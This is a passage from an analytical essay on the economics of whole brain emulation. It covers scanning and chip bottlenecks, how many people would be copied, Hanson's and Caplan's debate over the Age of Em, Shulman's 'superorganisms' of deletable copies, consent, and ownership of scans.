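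These results depend on uncertain estimates. Nobody has built the microscope, the chip stock is a projection, and no emulation exists to check the memory requirement. The example is mainly useful for seeing how the answer changes with each input.

| Change to the example | Templates after three years | Most copies at once | Copies per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| Ten plants | 30 | 5,000 | 167 |
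| One brain takes three years | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 chips per emulation | 3 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| 40,000 chips per emulation | 3 | 2,500 | 833 |
| Emulations get 1% of the chips | 3 | 50 | 17 |
| Eight times as many chips | 3 | 40,000 | 13,333 |
| Each emulation needs a thousandth of the hardware | 3 | 5 million | 1.7 million |

The 1% row is probably the most realistic for the first few years, because emulations would compete with other software for chips. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model. Even at 1%, one plant would need 50 years to scan as many people as the computers could run.

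Templates can be stored until there are enough chips to run them. Storing 2 petabytes at ordinary cloud prices costs about $40,000 a month, roughly what it costs to run one emulation for an hour.

### When scarce scanning would also mean fewer copies

No one can be copied until the first scan is finished. If an emulation needs four rounds of staining and imaging, the plant in the example takes four years per brain, so after three years there are no copies, however many chips exist.

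Scanning and computing might also compete for the same money. At $25,000 per chip, the $1–2 billion spent on a plant's microscopes would buy the hardware for two to four emulations. That would be a noticeable share if the world had enough hardware to run only 50 emulations, but would hardly matter if it had enough for 5,000.

Ownership could have a larger effect. Suppose the number of copies employers want falls steadily as the price rises, and that they would want 8,000 if copies cost no more than the hardware. Competing owners would supply 5,000, the most the chips can run. A company that owned the only template would maximise its profit by supplying half of the 8,000, or 4,000, leaving a fifth of the chips idle. In the standard economic model of competition between a few sellers, three owners of equally useful templates would want to supply 6,000 in total, so the chips would again be the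 limit. Scarce templates therefore reduce the number of copies when they give one owner a monopoly and the chips can run more copies than that owner would choose to supply.

Demand for copies could also run out because the templates are unsuitable for the remaining work. A chemist's copies could do chemistry and learn related work, but employers might have little use for a millionth copy. Employers could then use more copies if the templates were more varied.

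### When is a second template worth scanning?

The cost of a copy has two parts:

cost per copy = scan cost ÷ number of copies + running cost

Once a template has many copies, the price of the scan hardly affects the cost of each copy. Renting 20,000 chips to run one copy, at $2 an hour each, costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A $1 billion scan used for a single copy adds about as much as three years of running costs. Split between 17 copies, the scan adds about $60 million each, and split between 1,667 copies it adds only $600,000 each, less than 0.2% of one year's running cost.

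A second template is worth scanning if its copies would be enough of an improvement:

extra value per copy per year × copies × years in use > cost of the second scan

Competition should push the value of a copy's work down towards its running cost. The rule then becomes simpler:

percentage improvement > scan cost ÷ total running cost of the copies that would switch

Suppose 25 of 50 copies would switch to the new template for one year. Running those 25 costs about $8.8 billion, so a $1 billion scan pays for itself if the new copies are at least 11% better. If 2,500 of 5,000 copies would switch, an improvement of just over 0.1% is enough. Making emulations more efficient doesn't change this, because if each one needs a thousandth of the hardware, the same chips can run a thousand times as many for the same total cost.

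So anyone who spends heavily on running emulations has a good reason to pay for more scans. A second template might cost somewhat more than its scan, because people's genes affect how their neurons learn, and researchers might need new experiments for each person. But the number of templates would stay small only if spending more money couldn't produce scans quickly, or if copies of another person would be hardly any better than copies of the people already scanned.

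### Few by scarcity or few by choice

Hanson expects many copies of relatively few people. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of mass-copied emulations, or "ems". Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. If Google needs a thousand programmers, it can find one who is very able and hard-working and copy her a thousand times. It has no reason to copy the second-best programmer in the world, even if he is nearly as good.

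Competition makes this selection stricter. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another. The extra copies lower wages and raise hardware rents until the two are equal. If one person's copies produce 5% more per chip than another's, their owners can pay 5% more for chips, and the less productive copies can no longer cover their costs.

Different jobs suit different people, so Hanson doesn't expect copies of one person to fill them all. In his 2012 talk, he suggested that perhaps 300 people out of seven billion would supply most of the emulations. The book raises this to about a thousand, which Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes as enough to provide the variety the economy needs. Both numbers are guesses, because they depend on how well one person can learn another's job, and nobody has measured that for minds that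 can keep training for as long as their owners pay.

In the worked example, one plant would take 300 years to scan 300 people, and even 30 plants would take ten. Scanning capacity would therefore limit the number of templates in the early years. Hanson's selection would limit it only later, if scanning became cheap.

Cheaper scanning would help show whether templates are few because scanning is scarce or because of selection. If scanning is the limit, ten times as many scans should produce about ten times as many templates in regular use. If selection is the limit, many more people might be scanned, but most of them would have only a few copies. The number of people scanned would then be a misleading measure of how varied the population is. A better measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each template's share of all copies. If one person out of a thousand supplies half the copies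 and the other 999 supply equal shares of the rest, this measure is about four, the same as for a population with four equally common templates.

Early scarcity might also have lasting effects. Hanson mentions that the first emulations might gain an advantage by filling many jobs and building up experience before they had rivals. But later scans would probably be better, and nobody could rescan the first people to capture what their scans had missed.

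### Caplan's objections

In his review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that employers would copy a tiny, hand-picked group. He objects that Hanson often predicts how emulations would behave from how people typically behave in the same situation, even though employers wouldn't pick typical people. Caplan asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, much of Hanson's detailed picture of emulated society would be wrong.

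This is a good objection, and it matters more when there are fewer templates, because averages over humanity might help predict what a thousand people are like but are little use for predicting three. It isn't clear that selection would favour docility, though. Hanson describes the most-copied people as workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists, billionaires or heads of state, and many jobs at that level require people to disagree with their employers. Employers might want docile copies for routine work and quite different people to run a company.

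Caplan also thinks Hanson greatly overestimates economic growth. If emulations are bad at any crucial task, slower biological humans have to do it, and the whole economy has to wait for them. Having only a few people to copy would make such gaps more likely. Five thousand copies of three people might include nobody with the aptitude for some essential job, and making more copies of the same people wouldn't help.

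### Groups of copies

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers how copies of the same person might cooperate. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He compared such groups to social insects in a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

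The main advantage comes from an emulation's willingness to be deleted. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy of that saved version for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to avoid deletion.

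Saved copies would also make emulations easier to trust. The owner could test one copy in staged situations, inspect its software, and then use thousands of others with the same motives. Replacing each one after a short time would stop their values from drifting apart. Shulman suggests that such groups could staff an entire army or police force, or enforce a treaty between rival states, with each side's copies watching the other's. He also warns that a group used to deletion might accept losing 90% of its members in a war, because it could replace them.

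Hanson was sceptical in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that people share values closely in small teams but much less in nations, even though nations would also benefit from coordination. Copies that learned different jobs would adapt in different ways, and there might be no way to merge what they had learned into one mind. Restarting them all from one all-round copy would lose those adaptations, and that copy might be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains more cheaply.

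Hanson's point about specialists seems right for long or complicated jobs. His comparison with nations is weaker, because a nation's citizens don't start with the same memories and motives. But Shulman's superorganisms need cheap computing as well as few templates. With 17 copies per template, each would be the size of a small department.

Scarce scanning would make the copies of each scanned person a larger share of all emulations. With three people scanned, the average share would be a third, compared with 0.3% if 300 were scanned. That concentration wouldn't by itself give one group of copies control. Hanson remarked in a discussion on Overcoming Bias that most of humanity's descendants could be copies of one person without forming a single ruling power.

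### Who would be scanned first?

Employers would prefer to scan a healthy, highly skilled person in mid-career. But destructive scanning would kill that person, and most countries would treat it as homicide, so the first templates would more likely be people who had already died or were about to.

People in cryonic storage have already died, and many hoped for revival, but their brains are often in poor condition. Agreeing to revival also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to thousands of working copies. Dying volunteers could discuss the terms, and a planned death would allow much better preservation. However, many of them would be old, and diseases that damage the brain would rule others out. The sponsor of the first scan might also choose a relative, a loyal employee or himself.

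The first scan would carry the most risk, because the team might discover afterwards that it had missed an essential protein. A dying person has less to lose from this than a healthy one. The first people scanned could therefore be quite different from those employers would later most want to copy.

Requiring consent might reduce the choice less than it seems. Suppose suitability for a job follows a normal distribution, willingness is unrelated to it, and the sponsor can identify the best candidate:

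| Number of willing candidates | Expected suitability of the best one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 3.0 standard deviations above average |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 100 million | 5.7 |

If only one person in a hundred agrees, the pool shrinks from 100 million to 1 million, but the best candidate is less than one standard deviation worse. Choosing from the roughly 500 people in cryonic storage would lower the quality of the best candidate much more. Alexander worries about the moral implications, because an emulation economy could copy the 1% of people who accept a practice and ignore the 99% it horrifies.

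Some people might not regard a destructive scan as death. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. It is easier to say in a survey that the traveller survives than to volunteer for a destructive scan, especially when the first emulations may not work properly.

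### Consent after the scan

A person might agree to a scan but not to unlimited copying, certain kinds of work or routine deletion. Hanson answers that an emulation can accept the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made, and the copy will remember agreeing. This arrangement works best when the emulation has already done similar work. The first template would have agreed while still a living person, without knowing what being an emulation was like, and every copy would inherit that decision.

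Owners might also break the agreement. Hanson argues that pain is rarely useful for motivating workers in modern jobs, since employers rarely use it. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built the bomb under threat of execution. A copy that can't leave its computer is in a similar position unless the law gives it a way out.

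Scarce scanning would give the copies real bargaining power only if they, or somebody acting for them, could prevent the owner from restarting them from saved states. If there were three templates and one refused to continue, a third of the workforce could stop at once. But the owner could restart that template from a state saved before the refusal, as many times as necessary.

The argument matters only if emulations are people whose wishes count. Caplan complains in a summary on Econlib (2016) that Hanson tacitly assumes they are "just as human as you or me". Someone who rejects that assumption would see fewer reasons to limit copying, but the scanned person's consent to destroying their brain would still matter.

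### Who owns the scan?

Whoever controls the file decides how many copies to make. Shulman expects an unprecedented temptation to steal emulations, because labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does today. The law could punish unlicensed copying but would be hard to enforce. Copies that all wanted to stay scarce could limit their own numbers and keep their profits without help from the courts.

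Stealing an emulation would be difficult at first. Sending 2 petabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 18 days, and the thief would then need 20,000 chips to run one copy. Governments and large companies could manage both, but an ordinary software pirate couldn't. The risk would grow as emulations became smaller and hardware cheaper.

Hanson also expects some people to let anyone copy them, with a few restrictions. Anyone who paid for the hardware could then employ a copy, and other emulations could charge more only if they were better at the job. One freely available emulation could therefore end a monopoly on copies, even if nobody scanned another brain.

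### What a thousand copies have in common

Copies of one person start with the same blind spots, fears and gaps in knowledge, so an argument that deceived one would probably deceive many others. They would also share any fault in the scan. If the software implemented one of the person's learning rules slightly incorrectly, every copy might become anxious or confused after several months of work, and their owner might have to suspend them all.

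Extra copies also add less to group decisions than extra people do. If each copy's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the judgements of n copies gives:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If ρ is 0.9, averaging a thousand copies makes the typical error only about 5% smaller than one copy's, while averaging three different people with independent errors makes it 42% smaller. Real people share many mistakes too, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, but a second template could still be worth scanning even if it were no more able than the first.

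### Could training replace new scans?

Training copies separately is the simplest way to get more variety from one template. One copy could study medicine while another learned engineering, and the owner could then copy each specialist. At five times natural speed, ten years of training would take two years and cost about $700 million in computing, less than the $1 billion scan in the example. Training would become far cheaper as computing improved, while the cost of physically scanning a brain might fall more slowly.

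Training wouldn't give a copy another person's memories, and some people lack the aptitude for certain work. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, although he puts an emulation's most productive age between 50 and a few centuries. A template scanned at 85 might be much less able to learn new careers than one scanned at 30, which is another disadvantage of starting with people near death.

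Shulman proposes a more ambitious version, in which an owner would try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best-performing copies for the next round and delete the rest. With current hardware, running a thousand copies for a year would cost $350 billion and take a fifth of the 100 million chips in the example. The copies would also have to accept deletion, or somebody would have to impose it on them.

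### Could altered copies become different people?

Shulman suggests changing the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. He expects most attempts to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few to improve it. Alexander thinks some changes would be fairly easy, because software could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one region of the brain without side effects elsewhere. He worries that employers would use such changes to remove every thought unrelated to work, or would take control of the emulation's sense of reward.

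These changes might produce copies with different moods, attention spans or motives, but would be a poor substitute for scanning someone with different abilities, because nobody knows which synapses to alter to turn a lawyer into a mathematician. In his 2012 talk, Hanson considered only an early period when nobody can combine parts of different minds or merge copies that have diverged. If those limits hold, altering copies adds some variety, but much less than scanning more people.

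### Could builders do without a personal scan?

One reader objected on Overcoming Bias that scanning a particular person would be unnecessary. Once researchers understood the brain well enough to emulate it, they could emulate a generic baby and let it learn. This could remove the limit on templates, because babies with slightly different starting conditions and upbringings would grow into different people.

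But even builders who understood how neurons work would need to know how to connect 86 billion of them. Nobody can calculate a newborn's wiring from its genes, so the builders would need at least one detailed scan of an infant's brain, or partial scans of many. They would then have to provide a childhood. Twenty years at five times natural speed would take four years and cost about $1.4 billion in computing, more than the scan in the example. Human parents couldn't keep up with a child living at that speed, so the child would need emulated carers, each requiring another 20,000 chips. At natural speed the carers could be human, but the childhood would take twenty years and cost $7 billion.

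Pooling data from many adult brains might avoid the need for a childhood, if the result was a coherent mind. Such a mind might have general abilities without a real person's life story, and could train for different jobs. Either route could supply workers while scanning was scarce, but wouldn't help a dying person who hoped to continue as an emulation.
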